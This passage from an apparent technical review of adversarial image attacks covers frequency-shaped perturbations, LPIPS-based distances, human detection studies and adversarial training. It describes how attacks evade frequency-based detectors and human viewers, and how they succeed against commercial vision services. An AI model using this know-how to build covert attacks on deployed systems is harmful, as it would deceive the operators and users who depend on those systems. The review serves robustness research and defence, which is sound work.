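They used the Haar wavelet, the simplest kind, for which φ replaces each block of 2 by 2 pixels with its average. Suppose an attack changes a block's values from 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.95, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The average is still 0.5, so the penalty is zero. Brightening all four pixels by 0.05 would change each one just as much, but the penalty would be 0.2.

The other half of the attack alters the image so that its features inside the network become less like the original's and more like those of the most dissimilar picture in the same batch. The attack therefore doesn't need the network's list of classes.

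Luo and colleagues compared the attacks on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 network. SSA is their attack without the frequency penalty. FID compares the features of the altered and original images in another network, and the last column measures the change to φ(x). Lower is better in every column except success.

| Attack | Success | L2 size | Largest change | FID | Low-frequency change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
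| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 99.27% | 1.51 | 0.04 | 12.14 | 0.67 |
| PerC-AL | 98.78% | 4.35 | 0.12 | 11.56 | 1.59 |
| AdvDrop | 99.76% | 14.95 | 0.06 | 11.28 | 5.67 |
| SSA | 98.56% | 2.34 | 0.01 | 4.63 | 1.05 |
| SSAH | 98.01% | 1.81 | 0.01 | 3.90 | 0.06 |

AdvDrop is designed to drop detail, but it changed the low frequencies more than eight times as much as the Carlini–Wagner attack did. SSAH, which minimises low-frequency change, changed them by far the least. Its penalty on low-frequency change reduced that change from 1.05 to 0.06 but lowered FID only from 4.63 to 3.90. Most of SSAH's FID advantage over the older attacks therefore comes from how it attacks the features, not from the frequency constraint.

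FID is also an imperfect measure of visibility. Luo and colleagues say that it generally agrees with human judgement, but it relies on the features of Inception v3, so an invisible perturbation that disturbs those features would raise the FID.

Some of the reported sizes can't be right. The paper gives BIM an L2 size of 26.85 on ImageNet at a budget of 8/255, but changing every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by the full 8/255 gives an L2 size of only 12.2. The absolute figures in the L2 and low-frequency columns may therefore be unreliable.

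When Luo and colleagues tested SSAH against commercial services, they allowed changes of up to 8/255, so the images were not the faint ones in the table. On 200 photographs, the attack succeeded in 18.7% of cases against Microsoft Azure, 38.0% against Tencent Cloud and 36.6% against Baidu AI Cloud.

The formula also doesn't keep changes out of smooth areas. A faint chequerboard across a clear sky leaves every block's average unchanged, so it receives no penalty. In Luo and colleagues' pictures, the perturbations collect at edges and in texture, but the penalty itself doesn't cause this. Luo and colleagues judged visibility from computed scores and example images.

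#### Matching the picture's own spectrum

Software may easily find fine noise that is hard for people to see. *MANI-Pure* (2025) reports that common attacks concentrate their noise at high frequencies, where the altered images differ from clean ones. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) detects attacks from this kind of difference by feeding an image's frequency spectrum to simple classifiers.

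Yoshida and Okuda's IFAP, published in *IEEE Access* in December 2025, shapes its noise to match the spectrum of the image it alters, so a picture of coarse fabric gets coarse noise. According to Doshisha University's announcement, *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), the attack computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, then adjusts the perturbation's DCT coefficients to follow an envelope derived from the image.

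To measure the match, Yoshida and Okuda introduced a score called Frequency Cosine Similarity. The cosine similarity of two spectra a and b is

(a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖)

which equals 1 when they have the same shape. Multiplying the noise by ten leaves the score unchanged, so a perfect match is no sign that the noise is faint. IFAP also has an advantage on this score because it shapes its noise to do well on it.

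Doshisha University states that images altered by IFAP resembled the originals more closely in structure and texture than those altered by earlier attacks. It also states that IFAP fooled a wide range of networks and survived JPEG compression and blurring better. The announcement gives no success rates or scores and describes no test with viewers. The JPEG claim is plausible because most photographs contain mainly low frequencies, which compression preserves.

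For the same reason, the claim that the noise is subtler needs evidence from human viewers. SSAH shifts changes towards high frequencies to hide them, whereas matching the spectrum of a typical photograph shifts them towards low frequencies, which people often see better. The photograph's own content may mask the noise, but only where the two overlap. For example, the forest in a picture that is half forest and half sky adds fine detail to the spectrum, but noise with that spectrum could fall on the sky, where there is little detail to mask it.

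### Distances learned from human judgements

Researchers can fit a distance to people's judgements of image similarity instead of choosing one aspect of vision. The best-known example is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues published in 2018. They showed people a small patch of an image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. The data set contains about 484,000 judgements.

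LPIPS passes both images through an image classifier such as AlexNet and compares the features in several layers:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(x′))‖²

The inner sum covers the Hₗ × Wₗ positions in layer l, and fₗ is the features at one position, rescaled to length 1. The weights wₗ set how much each feature counts and are trained so that the distance matches the human answers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger patterns. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* cites the finding that LPIPS matches human judgments better than SSIM does.

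The viewers ranked distortions against each other, so their answers don't establish the value of d at which a difference becomes noticeable. An attacker who limits d to 0.1, for example, still has to find out whether people notice the difference at that value.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* includes an attack that minimises the LPIPS distance needed to make the network give a wrong label. It can also minimise CIEDE2000, L1 or L2 instead. In 2021, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed attacks that keep the LPIPS distance within a fixed limit, and they also used these attacks to train classifiers.

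### When the distance itself is the weak point

LPIPS uses a neural network to measure the distance between images, so adversarial attacks can fool it too. A search for the most damaging image within a small LPIPS distance of the original may find one that looks plainly different, because the search exploits errors in LPIPS as readily as errors in the classifier.

Such errors exist wherever different images produce nearly the same features. Suppose the only feature is the average of two neighbouring pixels. Raising one by 0.3 and lowering the other by 0.3 leaves the feature unchanged, so the distance is zero although both pixels have visibly changed. A real network has many features but still discards much of the image. The human judgements used to train LPIPS covered distortions such as blur, noise and compression, but not images that an optimiser had designed to exploit the distance.

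Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen reported in 2019 that attacks on LPIPS can make its scores sharply contradict human judgement. Their alternative, E-LPIPS, averages the distance over random transformations of the two images, so a perturbation has to distort the distance under many transformations at once.

Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed two other remedies in 2023. R-LPIPS uses features from adversarial training. LipSim uses a network f whose features can't move further than the image does:

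‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂

A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.1 can therefore move the features by at most 0.1. This limits how much a tiny change can alter the learned distance, but the proof relies on the L2 norm, which learned distances were meant to replace.

The inequality doesn't answer the objection about attacks on classifiers, though. It prevents a barely visible change from producing a large distance, but an attacker with a perceptual budget wants a visible change that produces a small distance. A network that gives the same output for every image satisfies the inequality, even though its distance between any two images is zero. LipSim avoids this only because it is trained to separate images that people find different, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that the training succeeded.

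Image distance measures that are more robust to adversarial attacks may also agree better with human judgements. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that adversarial training of CLIP, a network that matches images with text, improved both properties in distances based on its features.

A learned distance is more trustworthy when the attack hasn't optimised it. Shirian and colleagues chose their caps on individual changes by attack success alone, so the fall in LPIPS and DISTS they found after applying the caps is useful evidence.

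Combining several measures helps less than one might expect. Sharif and colleagues point out that if an attack must satisfy two measures, it still misses every image that either measure wrongly rejects. If it must satisfy at least one, it can still use every image that either wrongly accepts. They recommend running tests with people as well as computing scores.

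## What do people notice when they are tested?

People who are looking for alterations usually miss changes of 1/255 and can often spot changes of 8/255, although detection rates vary widely between studies. In a large test of unrestricted attacks, viewers rated altered images as far less real than ordinary photographs. Other experiments suggest even very small changes can slightly bias people's choices.

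### What the viewers have to judge

Researchers ask viewers one of three questions: whether an altered image differs from the original beside it, whether it looks altered when seen alone, or what it shows.

Asking people what an altered image shows tests whether they can still identify it, but not whether they can see the change. Sharif and colleagues ran such a test with 399 people. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which introduced the sparse attack JSMA, reports a similar test with 349 people. When the attack had changed less than 14.29% of a digit's pixels, or about 112 of 784, people recognised 95% of the images as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that limit, they named 71% correctly.

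When viewers judge single images, the results also depend on how readily they say "altered". Vision researchers separate this readiness from the ability to see the change by calculating

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of altered images that a viewer flags, F is the share of clean images that the viewer flags by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose two viewers each flag 60% of the altered images. One also flags 5% of the clean images, which gives a d′ of 1.90. The other flags 40% of them, which gives only 0.51. A viewer who can't tell the images apart at all has a d′ of zero, whatever share they flag.

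### How large a change do people notice?

Researchers have often set the limit on perturbation size by looking at examples themselves. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) used this method to estimate that sign-based perturbations become visible at about 15 pixel-value steps, close to the limit of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues used.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka's tests on 330 people suggest a lower limit for imperceptible perturbations. Participants judged photographs of birds one at a time. They almost always missed the smallest perturbations, of 1/255, but flagged more than half of the images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. False alarms are unlikely to explain these rates, because people who often flagged clean images would also have flagged many images at 1/255.

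The conditions helped the participants. Before the test, they saw a clean image next to one perturbed at 8/255, and another clean image next to one perturbed at 1/255. The test itself also included the original images among the altered ones.

An attacker can fool an ordinary network on this kind of photograph without making visible changes. With a budget of 1/255, AutoAttack reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on the bird photographs from 73.7% to 0.15%. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, the same budget fooled the network on about a fifth of the images that it normally classified correctly. The share rose to 61% at 4/255 and 87% at 8/255, budgets at which people noticed the changes more often than not. Adversarial training didn't stop the attack, but to fool the network more often, the attacker had to make changes that people were more likely to see.

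The table compares these results with those of other human tests. Budgets are in steps of 1/255.

| Images and viewers | Task | 1–2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 330 people | Is this image perturbed? | Mostly missed | Flagged more than half the time | Flagged over 80% of the time | – |
| Images for models that also process text | Is this image perturbed or clean? | – | – | 27.4% flagged | 42% flagged |
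| Faces, 26 people | Which of these two is perturbed? | – | Chance level | – | – |
| Pictures for pose estimation, 36 people | How different are these two, from 1 to 3? | Average below 2 | Average below 2 | Average below 2 | Average above 2.5 |
| Photographs with a perturbed patch, 28 people | Which of these two is adversarial? | – | – | – | 94.5% found |

No single detection threshold fits all these results. At 8/255, viewers flagged from 27% to over 80% of the altered images. At 4/255, people comparing faces with the originals did no better than chance, even though having the original should have made the task easier than judging a bird on its own. The choice of pictures may partly explain these differences, since many bird photos have a plain background of sky or water, where noise is easy to see. The studies also used different attacks and instructions.

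The pose-estimation ratings come from *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), a study of networks that locate people's joints in a picture. Participants always saw the original on the left and the altered image on the right. They gave a 1 if they saw no difference, a 2 if they saw a difference that didn't annoy them, and a 3 if the difference annoyed them. An average below 2 doesn't show that the changes were invisible, because the average is 1.8 when four out of five people see a difference that doesn't annoy them and the fifth sees none.

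Very small changes seem to escape notice. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological* (2022), 50 people recruited online looked for perturbations designed to change the activity of neurons in inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects. When the perturbations had a size of 1, people were right 51% of the time, and chance is 50%. If that size is an L2 length and the image has 224 by 224 pixels, the typical change to a colour value is about two-thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

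A norm also can't give one threshold that works for every image. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested at what point people just notice that an image has changed, and compared their judgements with several measures of the change's size. None of the pixel norms matched the judgements, and neither did SSIM, distances between a network's features or a version of Wasserstein distance. The L3 norm, which weights large changes more than L2 does but less than L∞, came closest, but its value still varied considerably among images that people found just noticeably different.

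### Why finding no difference is not enough

When viewers rate real and altered images for realism, a standard statistical test may find no significant difference between the average ratings. The images may look alike, or the study may have been too small or the ratings too inconsistent to detect a difference. A researcher could therefore make an attack appear invisible by testing very few people.

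An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the attacker. The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The usual procedure, called two one-sided tests (TOST), assumes that the true difference is at least m in one direction or the other, and asks whether the data rule out both possibilities. If d is the measured difference and SE its standard error (the uncertainty in d), the two test statistics are

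(d + m)/SE and (m − d)/SE

In a large study, both must exceed about 1.645 for equivalence at the 5% level.

For example, suppose real images score 0.1 points higher than altered ones and the margin is 0.2. In a small study with a standard error of 0.2, the ordinary test statistic is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, which is far from significant. But the equivalence statistics are only 1.5 and 0.5, too low to show that the images look alike. With a standard error of 0.03, the ordinary statistic is 3.3, which is clearly significant, but the equivalence statistics are 10 and 3.3, high enough to show that the difference is too small to matter. Treating a non-significant difference as evidence that the images look alike would therefore favour the less precise study.

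The same reasoning applies to accuracy. In 10,000 two-choice trials, 51% correct is two standard errors above chance. This suggests that viewers can see some difference, but in an equivalence test with a margin of, say, three percentage points, their accuracy would still count as practically equal to chance.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, so researchers need to justify the margin and preferably choose it before collecting data. A test on averages can also miss a few conspicuous images if the rest look very convincing.

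### Seven unrestricted attacks, none of them invisible

*SCOOTER*, by Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, applies this test to unrestricted attacks, which have no limit on how much each pixel changes. The main study had 346 participants and covered six attacks. Three change colours, and the other three use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

All the attacks targeted the same ResNet-50, which had been adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They checked these by hand, because many ImageNet pictures already have watermarks, borders or colour filters that viewers could mistake for an attack.

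Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited image in at least five of six pairs. The researchers made these edits with an ordinary photo editor, so that nobody learned to recognise a particular attack. Each participant then rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). They saw the images one at a time, drawn at random, so they didn't necessarily see both versions of a picture. The researchers included six further images to check whether participants were paying attention. Of the 599 people invited, 346 passed all the checks and completed the study.

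Fazlija and colleagues set the equivalence margin at 0.2 points in either direction, based on how much the average rating of real photographs varied when they repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments. They later tested a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, which is built on other networks without access to the target, on another 50 people.

| Attack | How it changes the image | Network fooled | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
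|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | Shifts hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation network | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | Gives each region colours taken from similar scenes | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Adjusts a diffusion model's internal version of the image | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Samples images close in meaning to the original | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
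| ACA | Searches among images that a diffusion model can generate | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | Transfers perturbations from several other networks | 3.6% | −0.52 | 0.49 | 1.01 |

Every attack failed the equivalence test. The gaps were 5 to 14 times the margin, and the test statistics were strong evidence of a real difference. This evidence matters because a small study can fail an equivalence test even when people don't see the changes.

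The two attacks that people found most convincing were also the least successful against the network. NCF fooled the network most often but produced the least convincing images, with prominent colours spread across the whole picture. The trade-off isn't strict, since ACA fooled the network three times as often as SemAdv and had a slightly smaller gap. Viewers saw only successful attacks, which may also make AdvPP and GA-DMI-FSA seem more convincing than they are. They succeeded on just 241 and 108 photographs, probably those that needed the least change.

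The more convincing altered images also made people trust real photographs less. Real images had an average rating of about 0.9 to 1.0 in the first four experiments, but only 0.59 with AdvPP and 0.72 with ACA. Participants in those two experiments took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the others. The test uses the gap between the ratings of real and altered images because the ratings of altered images alone would miss this effect.

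#### Why computed scores got the order wrong

Fazlija and colleagues also ranked the six original attacks by combining eight automated measures of image quality and variety. The result was close to the reverse of the human ranking. NCF came first, although people found it the least convincing, and AdvPP and ACA came last, although they had the smallest gaps.

Sample size probably explains part of this reversal. One of the measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the whole set of altered images with the set of real ones, and it tends to be larger for smaller sets. NCF had the best distance, 147, with about 2,735 successful images, while AdvPP had the worst, 1,865, with 241. NCF's better score may therefore reflect how often its attacks succeeded rather than how real its images looked.

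Comparing individual images avoids this problem, but the scores still did poorly. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with people's ratings of the same images. TOPIQ, a learned score of image quality, did best overall, but its rank correlation with the ratings was at most 0.46, for SemAdv, and close to zero for cAdv, AdvPP and ACA. Some of these correlations are low partly because the ratings are noisy. The NCF images, for example, had fewer than two ratings each on average. The AdvPP images had about ten each, so noise is a weaker explanation for their low correlation.

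GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, did better as a rough filter. It rated 96% of the real photographs positively and 89–95% of the images from four of the attacks negatively. It gave negative ratings to only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of those from AdvPP, the most convincing attack. Screening one attack this way would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a human study.

#### What the result covers

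None of the seven attacks was a fast-gradient, sparse or low-frequency attack of the kinds described earlier. The study therefore can't show whether people would notice a one-step perturbation of a panda image, or pixel changes hidden with the σ-map.

Using a hardened network may also have made the attacks look worse, because an attack on an ordinary network could stop at a smaller change. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that NCF and cAdv produced stronger colours in their study than in the original papers, and suggest this could be due to either the hardened network or a favourable choice of examples in those papers. To check whether their results were specific to this network, they tested the altered images on four ordinary networks. Images that fooled more of these networks were not consistently easier or harder to notice. But all the images had been made to fool the hardened network, so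 this test doesn't show how an attack aimed at an ordinary one would look.

The participants knew that some images were edited and had shown that they could recognise obvious edits, so casual viewers would probably notice less. The participants' median age was 29, and people from South Africa were overrepresented.

### Can a small change bias what people choose?

A change that people don't notice could still influence their judgement. Researchers test this by asking viewers what an image shows or resembles, then checking whether they tend to give the answer the attack was designed to produce.

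Zhou and Firestone reported in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often anticipate the labels machines gave to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. Many of those images were plainly artificial, so the result concerns how people interpret strange pictures, not whether they notice small changes. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and the networks. People seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and from the limited choice of answers, and agreement fell to near chance when the experimenters controlled for such factors.

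#### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered ordinary photographs and showed them to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each. A rapid series of high-contrast patterns followed each image to interrupt further visual processing. Viewers then chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The short exposure caused mistakes even on unaltered images, which made it easier to measure a small influence from the alterations.

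Elsayed and colleagues made the perturbations by attacking ten networks together. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, with more blur away from the centre. This kept the attack from relying on detail that viewers couldn't see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 steps on the 255-step scale, a limit deliberately set large enough for people to notice the changes.

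Noise alone can make a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment also included pictures with the perturbation added upside down. Flipping the perturbation kept its size and texture but broke its match with the photograph, and the flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. The evidence for this difference was strong for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

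In another control, both answer choices were wrong. A viewer might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the perturbation only made the image less clear, it would favour neither answer. With a budget of 40 steps, people in all three groups chose the targeted class more than half the time.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the size of the effect in what is probably the same experiment, since it had the same design and number of participants. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control (a Cohen's d of 0.66). They also found that the large perturbation might cause some of the effect by covering up useful parts of the image. When 50 other people classified cats and dogs without a time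 limit, their error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control.

#### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tried budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Since both versions showed the same object, the object itself couldn't decide the answer. Three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used different pairs:

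| Pair of images | Weakness of the comparison | Bias above the 50% chance level (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | The attack might simply sharpen one image and blur the other | 3 to 5 points |
| An image perturbed towards "cat", and the same image with that perturbation flipped left to right | One version might look more distorted | 5 to 7 points |
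| An image perturbed towards "cat", and the same image perturbed towards "truck" | The question may seem nonsensical | 5 to 7 points |

(The classes are examples. Each experiment used four targets or pairs of targets.)

The comparison between "cat" and "truck" has the best control for visible distortion. Participants had to choose the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Someone who always picked the cleaner image would give the same answer to both questions, which would match the attack once and contradict it once, for a score of 50%. To score consistently above 50%, participants must change their answer with the question.

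In a separate control for the flipped perturbations, the targeted images did look more distorted, but this didn't explain people's choices. There was also no credible evidence that the bias depended on how conspicuous the perturbation was, as measured by a version of the structural similarity index (SSIM). The effects disappeared when the data were shuffled.

The bias grew with the budget but was measurable even at 2 steps, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2 in each experiment. In the comparison between two wrong classes, people chose the version that the attack favoured on 52% of trials at this budget. A network not used to make the perturbations chose that version on 85.3%.

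Two extra choices in a hundred is a small effect, and it appeared only when the photograph's real content didn't help answer the question. When participants classified single images directly, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that such changes might influence many people slightly, perhaps by making a face seem more trustworthy, but they didn't test this.

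Redgrave and Czajka's participants usually missed changes of 1 or 2 steps, so a change of 2 steps could plausibly bias choices without being noticed. But this inference combines results from two different tasks. Redgrave and Czajka's participants judged one image at a time, while Veerabadran and colleagues' participants compared two versions with no time limit and answered a question that encouraged them to look for differences. To show that an unnoticed change biases choices, a study would have to measure both detection and bias in the same people, using the same images.

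## Does robustness to one kind of small change carry over to others?

Networks trained to resist one kind of small change usually gain some resistance to changes of a similar size and shape, but they can have almost none to very different ones. For example, a network trained to resist faint changes to every pixel still misclassifies most images when an attacker recolours ten pixels.

### Training on attacked images

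Adversarial training runs an attack on the training images and teaches the network to label the results correctly. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over training images of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst perturbation of each image for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Each weight update changes which perturbations do the most damage, so the attack has to run again throughout training.

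For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer. The earlier four-pixel score can move by at most 0.12 if no pixel changes by more than 0.1. Training against the worst case therefore means computing the usual loss as if every score were 0.12 closer to the wrong answer. For labels y = +1 and y = −1, the loss becomes

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to L1 weight decay, a standard penalty on the same sum. The difference is that the adversarial term can fade once the classifier labels an image confidently enough, whereas weight decay keeps pushing the weights down.

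Deep networks have no such formula, so Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to approximate the inner maximum. They minimised the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM examples, recomputing the examples as the weights changed. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. With a larger network and a new stopping rule for training, the error rate on clean digits averaged 0.78%, compared with 0.94% for the original network without adversarial training.

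The hardened network was also partly protected against perturbations made on another network. It misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made on the ordinary network, while the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those made on the hardened one. When the hardened network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

### Why one step was not enough

The 17.9% figure measures resistance to the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used in training. A network can learn to resist that attack while other perturbations within the budget still fool it. In the earlier example of a curved loss, the full step did no damage but a half step did. Training only on full steps favors this kind of curvature. In the result, called gradient masking, damaging perturbations still exist, but an attacker can no longer find them by following the gradient.

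In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10, and it classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD. It was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images (90.3%), apparently because it had learned to infer the correct label from the perturbation, which depends on that label.

To fix this, they used PGD in training as well as in testing, which produced the hardened CIFAR-10 network that kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. This training takes much more computation, because every step of the attack requires another gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation.

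Single-step training can work if it starts from a random point inside the box, as Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020. Their ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 43.21% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in the RobustBench ranking that November, close to the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' much larger network.

But single-step training can also collapse partway through, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops towards zero while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Larger budgets make this more likely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD training with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single step. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 22.68% with N-FGSM and 23.78% with PGD. At 32/255, it was 0.00% with N-FGSM and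 4.13% with PGD. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* reports the same kind of collapse in single-step training against sparse attacks, where one gradient step often picks the wrong pixels.

### What the best networks achieve

*RobustBench* tests all its networks with AutoAttack, so that a defence can't look good because its inventors chose a weak attack. AutoAttack combines four attacks: a search for the nearest decision boundary, a random search that needs no gradients, and two versions of PGD. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The ranking also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence. This strictness matters because in November 2020 the ranking included four defences from the previous two years that kept less than 2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

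In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in the ranking with ordinary ones. The best robust accuracies were:

| Images and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
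| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

All four records date from 2024, and the ranking contained no newer network. They come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified networks that had already been through adversarial training. Whenever a feature inside the network is close to its average over the training set, the method replaces it with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can exploit them. The method raised the previous records by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

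I would treat gains of this size with some caution, though the report's tests can't settle the matter.

 The replacement makes the gradient zero wherever it applies, which can hinder gradient attacks, and only one of AutoAttack's four attacks does without gradients.

The last column of the table overstates how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also have different designs. When Bunzel compared networks of the same or similar design, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points for CIFAR-10 with the L∞ budget, 3.5 with the L2 budget, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published the clean accuracy of the exact one.

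### From one budget to another

Robustness within one budget does not guarantee robustness outside it, and the common budgets overlap only partly. On CIFAR-10, changing one colour value by 0.5 stays within an L2 budget of 0.5 but is about 16 times an L∞ budget of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget but has an L2 size of 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

Linear classifiers show why robustness to faint changes may not help against sparse ones. Suppose one classifier has the weights (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3) and another has (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Both sets of weights add up to 1.2, so an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.1 moves either score by 0.12. But an attacker who changes a single pixel by 0.5 can move the first score by 0.15 and the second by 0.45. L∞ training limits the sum of the weights but doesn't stop the classifier from relying heavily on one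 pixel.

Croce and Hein measured how far robustness carries over by training the same CIFAR-10 network in five ways. For L0 training they used their sparse attack PGD₀ with 20 pixels, and for σ-map training they used σ-PGD with 120 pixels. They then attacked 500 test images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | CornerSearch, 10 pixels of any colour | σ-PGD, 100 pixels | σ-CornerSearch, 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
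| Ordinary | 88.38% | 2.2% | 27.6% | 52.4% |
| L∞ | 79.90% | 10.8% | 50.4% | 63.6% |
| L2 | 80.44% | 13.8% | 53.2% | 66.0% |
| L0 | 82.31% | 46.0% | 34.6% | 58.2% |
| σ-map | 76.24% | 5.6% | 62.8% | 67.6% |

L∞ and L2 training helped a lot against σ-PGD's imperceptible changes but only a little against CornerSearch. L0 training did the opposite. In the last row, training against σ-PGD gave almost no protection against CornerSearch, even though both are sparse attacks.

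The size of the changes explains this better than their number. The σ-map allowed a change of 0.057 in the earlier example of a mid-grey pixel. If σ-PGD changed all three values of 100 pixels by that much, the perturbation would have an L2 size of about 1, compared with about 5.5 for turning ten pixels from black to white. For the network, a hidden sparse perturbation is therefore more like a faint perturbation of the whole image than a few bright specks.

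If an attacker can choose between CornerSearch and σ-PGD, the L0-trained network is the best of the five, but its accuracy is at most 34.6%. It could be lower, because the two attacks may fool different images.

On MNIST, L∞ training made the network more vulnerable to CornerSearch. When the attack could change 15 pixels, accuracy fell to 0.0%, compared with 9.2% for ordinary training and 55.4% for L2 training. The L∞-trained network kept 96.0% accuracy under SparseFool and 60.0% under PGD₀, so testing with only these weaker attacks would have missed the vulnerability. Both follow gradients, so gradient masking probably explains why they were less effective.

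### Training against several norms

The obvious response is to train against several budgets at once. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh compared training on whichever attack raises the loss most on each image with training on the average loss over all the attacks. Either way, the network has to resist more attacks, and it usually ends up less robust to each one than a network trained against that attack alone.

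Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the attacks more closely in 2020. At each step, their method tries the best move under each of the L∞, L2 and L1 budgets and keeps the one that raises the loss most, so one perturbation can combine all three types of move. On CIFAR-10, they reported 47.0% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods, when the attacker could choose among L∞ perturbations of 0.03, L2 perturbations of 0.5 and L1 perturbations of 12.

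These figures count an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, which is stricter than averaging accuracy across attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool the network on 40 of 100 images, with 20 images in common. The network has 60% accuracy under each attack but only 40% when the attacker can choose between them for each image.

### Ignoring the most extreme pixels

Defences against sparse attacks can change the network as well as its training. In *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022) use truncation. A linear layer normally multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. Their version discards the k largest and k smallest products before adding up the rest.

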